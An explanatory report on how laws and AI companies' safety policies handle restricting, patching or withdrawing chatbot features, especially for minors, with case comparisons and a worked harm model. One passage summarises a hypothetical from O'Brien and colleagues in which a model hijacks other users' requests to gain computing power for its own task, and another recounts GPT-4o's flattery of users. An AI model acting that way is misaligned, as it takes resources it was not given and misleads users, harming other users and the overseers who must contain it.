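Character.AI and Meta cut off minors' access without any apparent legal duty, and the Italian order that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT did not require a geoblock. Lawmakers have since given regulators more direct powers over AI products. Most of these powers apply to a whole product, a kind of output or the handling of data. Only a few laws single out a group of users, and nearly all of those define the group by age.

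### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* contains the technical definitions of "withdrawal" and "recall" in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system that is in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. Deployers are people and organisations that use AI for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

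This distinction suits physical products, since a toaster in a warehouse needs different treatment from one in a kitchen. It suits hosted chatbots less well, because the provider never hands over a copy. The definition of recall also fits hiring software better than a companion chatbot, because a teenager chatting at home isn't a deployer. Neither definition covers switching a system off for some users while leaving it on for others.

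The Act's main powers apply to different products and start on different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of those dates in July 2026.

| Provision | What it covers | What it allows or requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | High-risk systems | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
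| Article 93 | General-purpose models | The Commission may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 75 to 75c | Systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large platforms | The Commission's AI Office may investigate, order compliance and fine | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | A ban | 2 December 2026 |

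The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to act immediately once it has reason to think that its system breaks the EU AI Act, but the provider chooses the remedy "as appropriate". If exam-marking software turned out to be unfair only to pupils writing in a second language, the provider might switch it off for those pupils while repairing it, though the article doesn't make clear whether that would be enough. Companion chatbots and image generators usually fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 20 would not have applied to Character.AI or Grok even if it had been in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules were originally due to apply to the listed high-risk uses in August 2026. Systems already on the market at the new start date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

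The European Commission's *Article 93* comes closer to restricting one group of users, because it allows the Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available" of a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also negotiate first, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. A company could presumably offer to keep a capability from unverified users, and the Commission could then make that voluntary allowlist a legal obligation.

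ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok run on their own companies' models, so they fall under the AI Office. Under the European Union regulation, the Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a system on a single national market, but it must first notify that country's authority. The amended Act has no equivalent provision for restriction by age, although a ban in force since February 2025 covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age and is likely to cause significant harm. A provider accused of exploiting children in this way might respond by excluding them.

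### The powers behind the European cases

Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT were based on the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) lets a data protection authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. For a chatbot, a limit on processing amounts to a ban. But the authority has to find a fault in how the company handles data, so it could do little under this article about a chatbot that gives a teenager bad advice while handling her data lawfully.

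The Irish authority would now normally lead on OpenAI, but Article 66 lets another country's authority act urgently on its own territory for up to three months. Italy could therefore still impose an emergency block like the one in 2023, but could not maintain it alone for long.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires "very large" online platforms to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can give this designation to a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and has given it to X. These platforms must also assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 lists possible steps, including changing a feature's design and verifying users' ages to protect children. The company usually chooses the measure, and the Commission judges whether it is adequate and can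 fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The European Commission has already used the Digital Services Act to get a feature withdrawn from the EU. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a TikTok programme that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the programme, then promised to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The Commission made that promise binding in August, about 15 weeks after opening the case. The same procedure would work for an AI feature, although this programme wasn't one.

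The Commission is also investigating Grok under this law. Under the 2026 amendments, the first step in examining AI built into a very large platform is to check the platform's own risk assessments and audits. These will be of little help with Grok if, as Vergnolle found, X never assessed it in its reports.

### The ban on nudification tools

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 prohibits a function for all users, regardless of age, country or subscription. It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause of the ban covers child sexual abuse material.

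A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to produce such material, or by offering a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without major technical changes by the user. The second case matters for Grok because xAI could say that it built an image editor and not a nudification tool.

The regulation's preamble lists "usage restrictions" among possible safeguards, so limiting who can use a tool may count in a provider's favour. But the safeguards together must reliably prevent the material and take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them. A paywall like X's would almost certainly fail this test on its own.

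The ban also has a large gap. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Many of the pictures Grok made in January 2026 showed people in bikinis or underwear, and these may be lawful under the AI Act, however humiliating they are. Nor does the ban on using such tools cover a man who undresses a colleague's photograph at home, because it applies only to deployers, and private users aren't deployers. National criminal law and privacy law may still cover both cases.

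Enforcement had barely begun by early December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban began. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The figures come from research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned while pressing for enforcement, and a check on the first day can't show how well the ban will work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but a small operator with no assets in Europe may not fear them. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of these tools, which suggests it sees app stores and advertising as easier places to intervene.

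### Laws that restrict by age

Laws on companion chatbots take three approaches to minors. Some require companies to remove the chatbot for minors, some require a safer version, and some require only that companies tell users certain things.

| Law or bill | Status | What it requires | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is AI, a suicide protocol, break reminders for known minors and limits on sexual content | Safer version and disclosure |
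| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 2025 | Regular notice that the chatbot is AI, and a suicide protocol, for users of all ages | Disclosure, with a basic safeguard |
| New York S 9051 | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 | No companion chatbots for under-18s | Removal |
| Federal GUARD Act | Introduced in October 2025; apparently not enacted | No AI companions for minors, and age verification | Removal |
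| Australia's industry codes | In force for AI companions since March 2026 | Age checks, and no sexual or self-harm content for minors | Safer version |

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law that lets minors keep using companion chatbots but requires safeguards. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that same month, saying it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

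California's protection for minors applies only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor. This weakens the protection, because a company that never checks ages is less likely to know. Another California law, AB 1043, should narrow this gap from January 2027. It requires operating systems and app stores to send developers a user's age range, and treats a developer that receives one as knowing the user's age.

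New York's newer bill would require roughly what Character.AI did voluntarily. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 1,000 minors as a separate violation, the maximum would be $25 million. After the legislature passed the bill, it still had to go to the governor. In 2026, Washington and Oregon took an approach closer to California's, with safeguards for minors that start in January 2027.

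These are a small part of what states have considered. The Future of Privacy Forum counted nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures during the year in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Each bill's definition of a companion matters as much as its requirements. A ban on companions for minors might remove ChatGPT for Teens or leave it untouched, depending on whether the definition covers a general assistant that can chat about feelings. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to get some of their key products exempted.

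Congress hasn't settled on an approach. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in the week Character.AI announced its ban. Later proposals have mostly been milder. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes one that would require parental safeguards and bar romantic conversations with children, which amounts to requiring a safer version for them. The House passed a package of online safety measures for children in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

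Australia's codes cover far more than companion chatbots, but the online safety regulator, eSafety, presented them as a way to stop these chatbots from having sexual or harmful conversations with children. A provider can comply by filtering the content for minors or by refusing minors altogether. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. Of the measures in force, Australia's codes go furthest in requiring companies to find out which users are minors, while California's law relies on what companies already know.

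### Free-speech challenges

The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, restricts governments, not companies, so Character.AI could exclude minors without raising a constitutional problem. A state that orders the same exclusion may face a lawsuit, and two Supreme Court decisions support different outcomes.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned selling violent video games to minors. It held that children have free-speech rights and that a state can't create a new category of forbidden speech just because it thinks the speech is bad for them. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, so the burden on adults was incidental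 and a less demanding test applied.

A law that keeps minors out of sexual chats has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A law that bars them from every companion chatbot is more likely to be struck down, because it would also block conversations about a fantasy quest or a bad day at school. The state could respond that it is regulating a product that fosters dependence, whatever the conversation is about. Laws that only require a factual notice, such as a reminder that the chatbot is AI, are easier to defend because courts usually review them less strictly.

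The power of regulators and courts to restrict a chatbot depends partly on whether its output is speech. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output is speech when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold that it was at that stage, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before she had to decide the question. No court appears to have ruled on a law that bars minors from using companion chatbots.

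A law can also be in effect for years before a court decides whether it is constitutional. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Critics also object on policy grounds. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, opposed another federal bill. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, argued that age verification and blanket bans had already failed for social media, and preferred parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. These arguments may persuade a legislature, but a court would consider the narrower question of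 whether the law restricts more speech than the Constitution allows.

### Whether a voluntary restriction protects the company

A company might hesitate to restrict a feature if a jury would treat the restriction as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces that risk. When a defendant takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use the measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly because a repair doesn't prove earlier fault, and partly because the law shouldn't discourage people from making things safer.

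Character.AI imposed its ban after Sewell Setzer's death. Had his mother's case gone to trial in federal court, she could not have used the ban to prove that the service was defective when he used it. But the rule has several limits:

- She could have used the ban for another purpose. If the company had claimed that excluding minors was impracticable, the ban would have been good evidence that it wasn't.
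- The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. If a fifteen-year-old registered as an adult came to harm in 2026, her lawyers could cite the 2025 ban to show that the company already knew of the danger.
- Several federal appeals courts have refused to protect measures that a government forced on the defendant. A company that waits for a law like New York's may lose the benefit of the rule.
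- Many courts admit the internal tests and reports that led to a measure, even when they exclude the measure itself.
- State courts have their own versions. California's supreme court held in 1974 that the state's rule doesn't apply to claims of strict product liability, where the plaintiff need not prove negligence.

A company that keeps a restriction out of evidence can still be liable. Judge Conway allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, including its failure to confirm users' ages. An age limit introduced later could not fix that defect for someone it had already harmed. Kentucky's attorney general still sued Character.AI in January 2026, about six weeks after the ban took effect.

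A restriction could help a company more against a request for a court order, since a judge has less reason to forbid something that has already stopped. But American courts are wary of this argument, because a defendant could stop when sued and start again once the case was over. The defendant has to show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to resume. Meta would struggle to show this because it described its pause as temporary.

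A restriction that works is evidence of reasonable care in claims over injuries that happen after it takes effect. But a company that overstates what a restriction does can face a new claim, as in Virginia's lawsuit over X's January statements about Grok. It is safer for a company to describe exactly which users and parts of the product a restriction covers than to announce that it has solved the problem.

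European law treats later safety measures differently. A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall or other safety intervention, including one by the manufacturer. If a company cut off minors in both markets, it could keep that fact from an American jury deciding whether its chatbot was defective, but a European court deciding the same question would have to consider it.

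## How do companies choose between repairing a model and withdrawing access?

Companies rarely publish the criteria they use to choose between repairing a model and withdrawing access. Their explanations come after the decision and seldom cover the options they rejected. For example, Meta said it didn't want to build parental controls twice, but didn't explain why it paused teenagers' access instead of patching the old characters. The best evidence of how companies choose is therefore their written safety policies and the pattern of their past decisions.

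### What companies have promised to do after launch

Most large AI developers have a frontier safety framework, a document on how the company will handle its models' most dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve such policies. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, but these mostly concern the initial decision to release a model.

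The frameworks also focus on disasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers severe harms such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A chatbot could do a great deal of harm to teenagers, one at a time, without reaching that threshold.

Anthropic once had the clearest commitments about what to do with a model that turned out to be too dangerous. METR quotes the section on restricting deployment from the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the company would take interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a less capable model for one subject. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one.

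Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the original policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current version (Anthropic, 2026) argues that when one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and would "strongly consider pausing" in others. The change log (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is true of any company and gives outsiders nothing to check.

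OpenAI comes closer to a rule for choosing between responses. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reviews a model's safeguards and tries to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This favours restricting some users over withdrawing a model from everyone, if the restriction would work. The company's leaders make the final decision.

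OpenAI has an incident response plan, under which staff judge how serious a problem is, contain it and then fix its cause. The published description doesn't explain how they choose a way to contain it. The rules may have changed since, because OpenAI was reportedly rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

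The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI policies that METR quotes deal mainly with release. Google DeepMind weighs the safeguards against the risk and the scope of the deployment. Meta won't release a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack. Before release, xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on an honesty test. xAI's 2025 framework also covers emergencies after launch, when the company might cut off the accounts involved or shut the system down until it had a more targeted response.

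Several companies plan to treat groups of users differently, but their aim is to keep out attackers, not to protect vulnerable people. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In 2024 it planned to vet these partners for trustworthiness and for how beneficial their work was. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard. These are allowlists, and none of the commitments described here covers when a company should exclude minors or others harmed by a feature.

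System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, don't show how a company chooses between repairing a model and withdrawing access. Companies write them at launch, before they know how the public will use the model. Anthropic's newer risk reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months, are more promising because Anthropic must record noteworthy changes to its safeguards in them, but they cover only catastrophic risks.

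Outsiders also know little about how quickly companies could carry out a decision. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five companies. OpenAI told the institute that it could roll back a model worldwide and limit functions such as the use of outside tools. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year and had held at least one full emergency drill.

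### Planning for an incident

O'Brien and colleagues, whose taxonomy of restrictions appeared in 2023, also proposed a process for using them:

1. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds that will trigger a response and decides who has the authority to act. It also agrees on backup systems with customers who can't afford an interruption.
2. In monitoring and analysis, staff watch the model's outputs, user reports and the news, and separate real incidents from false alarms.
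3. In execution, they contain the damage, for example by disabling an account, and then repair the fault that caused it.
4. In recovery and follow-up, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outside auditors, restores the service and works out why it missed the problem.

Containment comes before repair because a repair can take much longer. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that run AI products, advises staff to restrict access or block known bad inputs within the first hour, extend the block to related cases within 24 hours, and fix the model or its filters over the following days or weeks. A company that follows this advice will usually both restrict access and repair the model, so its main decision on the first day is how many people to restrict.

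A paper by O'Brien and colleagues describes two hypothetical scenarios in which companies respond differently. In one, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour, which makes AI agents built on its model far more useful. Some people then use the agents to destabilise a small country and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on an allowlist, such as emergency services and energy companies. It spends several months identifying the attackers and adding further controls, then lifts the limit.

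In the other scenario, attackers use a leaked AI model to defeat the filters on a company's more capable model, which then gives out dangerous biological instructions. The company considers keeping access for allowlisted customers. But the leaked model is so good at hacking that attackers could take over those customers' accounts, so the company withdraws its model for everyone until it has trained and tested better defences.

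An allowlist also does little when the model is the problem. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. In their scenario, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except allowlisted customers once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. These customers keep getting faulty answers, which help staff find the cause, and staff then shut the model down completely.

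Companies also have reasons to do too little, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Withdrawing a model can break customers' products and damage the developer's reputation. The developer loses revenue while the model is off, and some customers may move to a rival permanently. If its contracts don't reserve the right to restrict the model, it may face legal claims. A cautious company can lose business to competitors that keep their models available, and open models may soon offer the same dangerous ability.

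Suggested remedies include clearer contracts, backup models and a mutual insurance fund like those shipowners use. Restricting only a few users avoids much of the cost without any of these measures, particularly if those users don't pay.

### Five decisions compared

The five decisions in the table show that companies have responded in different ways. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o was a product change rather than a safety measure, but it is a good test of what happens when a company withdraws a model people depend on. The last row comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

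| Decision | Trigger | Speed | Scope | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rolls back an update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users complained that it flattered them and agreed too readily | Began three days after the update was fully out, and took about a day | All ChatGPT users | An earlier version replaced the faulty one |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | At once | All ChatGPT users; developers kept access | Paying users got it back within about a week |
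| Google pauses Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Historically false pictures, such as Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms | Three weeks after launch, within days of the outcry | All Gemini users | Returned after about six months with a new image model, first for paying users |
| Apple pauses AI summaries of news alerts, January 2025 | False headlines that appeared to come from the BBC and others | Five weeks from the BBC's complaint to a test version of the fix | Everyone who installed the update | Returned later that year as an option with a warning |
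| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, June 2026 | General release of a model in the same class as one Anthropic had held back | From launch | Anyone who made such a request | None needed for other requests, which Fable 5 still handled |

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the problem came from a recent update and the previous version had been acceptable. It first tried to patch the model by changing its system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, then began the rollback the next day. Google and Apple had no acceptable earlier version of their features to restore, so they switched the features off.

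Apple's pause was slow partly because the summaries ran on users' devices. The company had to send out a software update, and phones without it could keep producing false headlines. Google and OpenAI could change their services on their own servers.

None of these companies cut off a group of users because the group was vulnerable, but two of them restored the feature to paying users first. A small group is convenient for testing a repaired feature, but a subscription doesn't make the pictures more accurate, and subscribers are the users a company most wants to please.

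Claude Mythos Preview is a contrasting case because Anthropic restricted it from the start. In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

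Anthropic used an allowlist for about two months, during which it didn't have to take anything away from anyone. When it opened access, it stopped limiting who could use the model and instead limited which requests the model would handle. In 2025, it had listed a similar interim measure, downgrading to a weaker model for one subject.

### Who suffers the harm

These cases, together with the restrictions on minors and on Grok, suggest five factors that should affect the choice. One is whether the harm is concentrated in a group the company can recognise, since a restriction can't help the people it leaves alone:

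fall in total harm = the group's share of the harm × the fall in harm within the group

Suppose minors bear 60% of the harm from a companion chatbot, and a restriction removes 61% of the harm to minors, as in the more favourable version of the remaining-harm model. Total harm then falls by 0.60 × 0.61, or about 37%. If minors bore 20% of the harm, the same restriction would reduce the total by about 12%.

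Neither Character.AI nor Meta has published an estimate of the share of harm that fell on minors. The companies may have restricted minors because they suffered most of the harm, or because an age limit is easy to defend in public. The faults in GPT-4o, Gemini and Apple's summaries fit the principle better, because anyone could encounter them and the companies' responses applied to all users.

The choice also depends on whether the harm falls on the user or on other people. When users harm others, an allowlist of vetted users can keep out abusers whom the company hasn't caught yet, which is why safety frameworks written with attackers in mind rely on allowlists. But a company can't vet millions of people who want to edit photos, so for a consumer product with this problem, it usually has to patch the model or withdraw access.

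Meta followed that logic when it withdrew its Instagram tagging option from everyone, but X limited Grok's public account to subscribers instead and soon needed broader measures. So this factor is more useful for judging what would work than for predicting what a company will do.

### How soon the company can verify a patch

A patch takes nothing away from harmless users, so it looks like the best response when the company can make one quickly. But it's hard to know whether a patch works. An AI model can answer the same question differently each time, and Microsoft warns that a single test can't verify a fix. It recommends testing under varied conditions and monitoring for a set period after each stage of the response.

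It takes a lot of testing to confirm that a patch has reduced a rare fault. If a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 test conversations with no harmful answers to be 95% confident that a patch had made the fault rarer than that. (With no improvement, the chance of 3,000 such conversations would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) This assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

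OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how that assumption can fail. The company later explained that its pre-launch tests had looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company in that position has little reason to trust the same tests when a patch passes them, and going back to a version people have already used for weeks is safer.

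Companies can underestimate how long a repair will take. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected Gemini to resume generating images of people within a few weeks, but it took about six months. A patch may also need a lot of extra computing to run. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

Some harms may be impractical to test for. A company can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot refuses a sexual request, but a teenager's dependence on a character builds up over months, so no test of Character.AI's filters could have ruled it out.

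### Who depends on the feature

The more people depend on a feature, the narrower a company will want its restriction to be. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested. Do and colleagues cite research in which some of them described the model as a friend. Sam Altman promised within a day or so to restore it for paying users. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice, and said that only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day.

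O'Brien and colleagues treated dependence as a reason for caution, since cutting off an emergency service could lead to deaths. With companion chatbots, dependence is also part of the alleged harm. The case for withdrawing the feature may be strongest for the users who would miss it most, so the company has to consider both how many people rely on it and what for.

Revenue also affects the choice, because subscribers can cancel and so have influence that free users lack. Teenagers probably bring in less subscription money than adults, so excluding them may cost the company little, even if some of them lose a great deal. That would make restricting minors attractive whether or not it was the best way to reduce harm.

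### What competitors and courts will do

Competition gives companies a reason to restrict less. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy also makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. Both policies concern catastrophic risks, but a companion chatbot company may similarly worry about losing users to rivals.

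Lawsuits and regulators push companies to restrict more. Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all faced legal pressure over harm to minors but responded differently. Legal pressure therefore seems to be a better explanation of why companies act than of which response they choose.

Differences between the products probably explain more about the companies' choices. OpenAI could hardly remove conversation from ChatGPT. Character.AI, unlike Meta, had no general assistant to offer instead, which may be why it tried filters first and took thirteen months to end the chats.

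### A patch, a restriction and a withdrawal compared

To compare the responses directly, suppose a feature does 100 units of harm a week, 60 to minors and 40 to adults, and add up the harm over 26 weeks. The example assumes the following:

- A patch takes eight weeks to build and verify. After that it halves the harm to everyone who still uses the feature.
- A restriction on minors starts at once and works as in the remaining-harm model. The company misses 10% of minors. Of those it catches, 20% get back in, 40% move to another service and the rest stop.
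- A feature withdrawal also starts at once. Nobody can get round it, so half the users stop and half move to another service.
- The other services are either much safer than the original, with 0.3 times the harm, or slightly worse, with 1.2 times.
- Users return to the feature when they regain access, and losing it does them no harm.

| Response | Who loses the feature | Fall in harm if other services are safer | Fall in harm if other services are worse |
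|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only | Nobody | 35% | 35% |
| Restriction, no patch | Minors, for 26 weeks | 37% | 17% |
| Restriction until the patch is ready | Minors, for 8 weeks | 46% | 40% |
| Restriction kept after the patch | Minors, for 26 weeks | 56% | 37% |
| Withdrawal until the patch is ready | Everyone, for 8 weeks | 61% | 47% |
| Withdrawal, no patch | Everyone, for 26 weeks | 85% | 40% |

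When the other services are safer, a patch and a restriction prevent about the same amount of harm here. If the company could verify the patch in less than about seven weeks, the patch alone would prevent more. A repair that took six months, as Google's did, would prevent no harm in this period.

Withdrawing the feature until the patch is ready does better than the patch alone in both columns, because it works during the eight weeks before the patch exists. But the table doesn't account for every adult losing the feature for those weeks, including the many it doesn't harm, some of whom may get real help from it. A withdrawal is easier to justify for a trivial feature, such as tagging an Instagram account, than for a general assistant.

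A less obvious result concerns the restriction after the patch. If the other services are safer, keeping minors out prevents more harm than letting them back in. If the other services are worse, it prevents less, because the company is now keeping teenagers away from a product that it has improved. In the original model, a restriction increased harm only when the other services were more than twice as harmful. Let *p* be the share of harm that a patch removes, *c* the share of restricted minors who get back in and *s* the share who move elsewhere. Keeping the restriction after the patch then does more harm than lifting it when the other services' relative harm exceeds:

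(1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) ÷ *s*

With the figures above, this is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 1. A better repair weakens the case for continuing to exclude anyone.

### Whether a restriction postpones the repair

A restriction can make a repair less urgent. Once a company has excluded the users who attract the most sympathy, it may face fewer complaints and less pressure from the press, while everyone else keeps using the same product. Jain made a similar objection to Character.AI's ban. With less pressure, a product team that has a lot of other work may never return to the problem.

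One argument for restricting access is that it gives a company time for a repair it would otherwise rush. A company that leaves all users exposed is under pressure to release the first patch that looks good, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o show how misleading that impression can be. Anthropic's allowlist for Mythos Preview partly supports this argument, since the company released a similar model with extra safeguards about two months later. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach more customers, and a company that has excluded mostly non-paying teenagers has less reason to hurry.

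The worked example compares releasing a patch after eight weeks without a restriction to restricting access until a later patch. If the services teenagers switch to are safer, the restriction is the better choice unless it delays the patch to about week 30. If those services are slightly worse, the restriction loses its advantage by about week 12, which allows only about four weeks of extra delay.

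Deadlines and published conditions, like those Italy set for OpenAI in 2023, would make such delays easier to see. Microsoft recommends explicit criteria for when each stage of a response ends.
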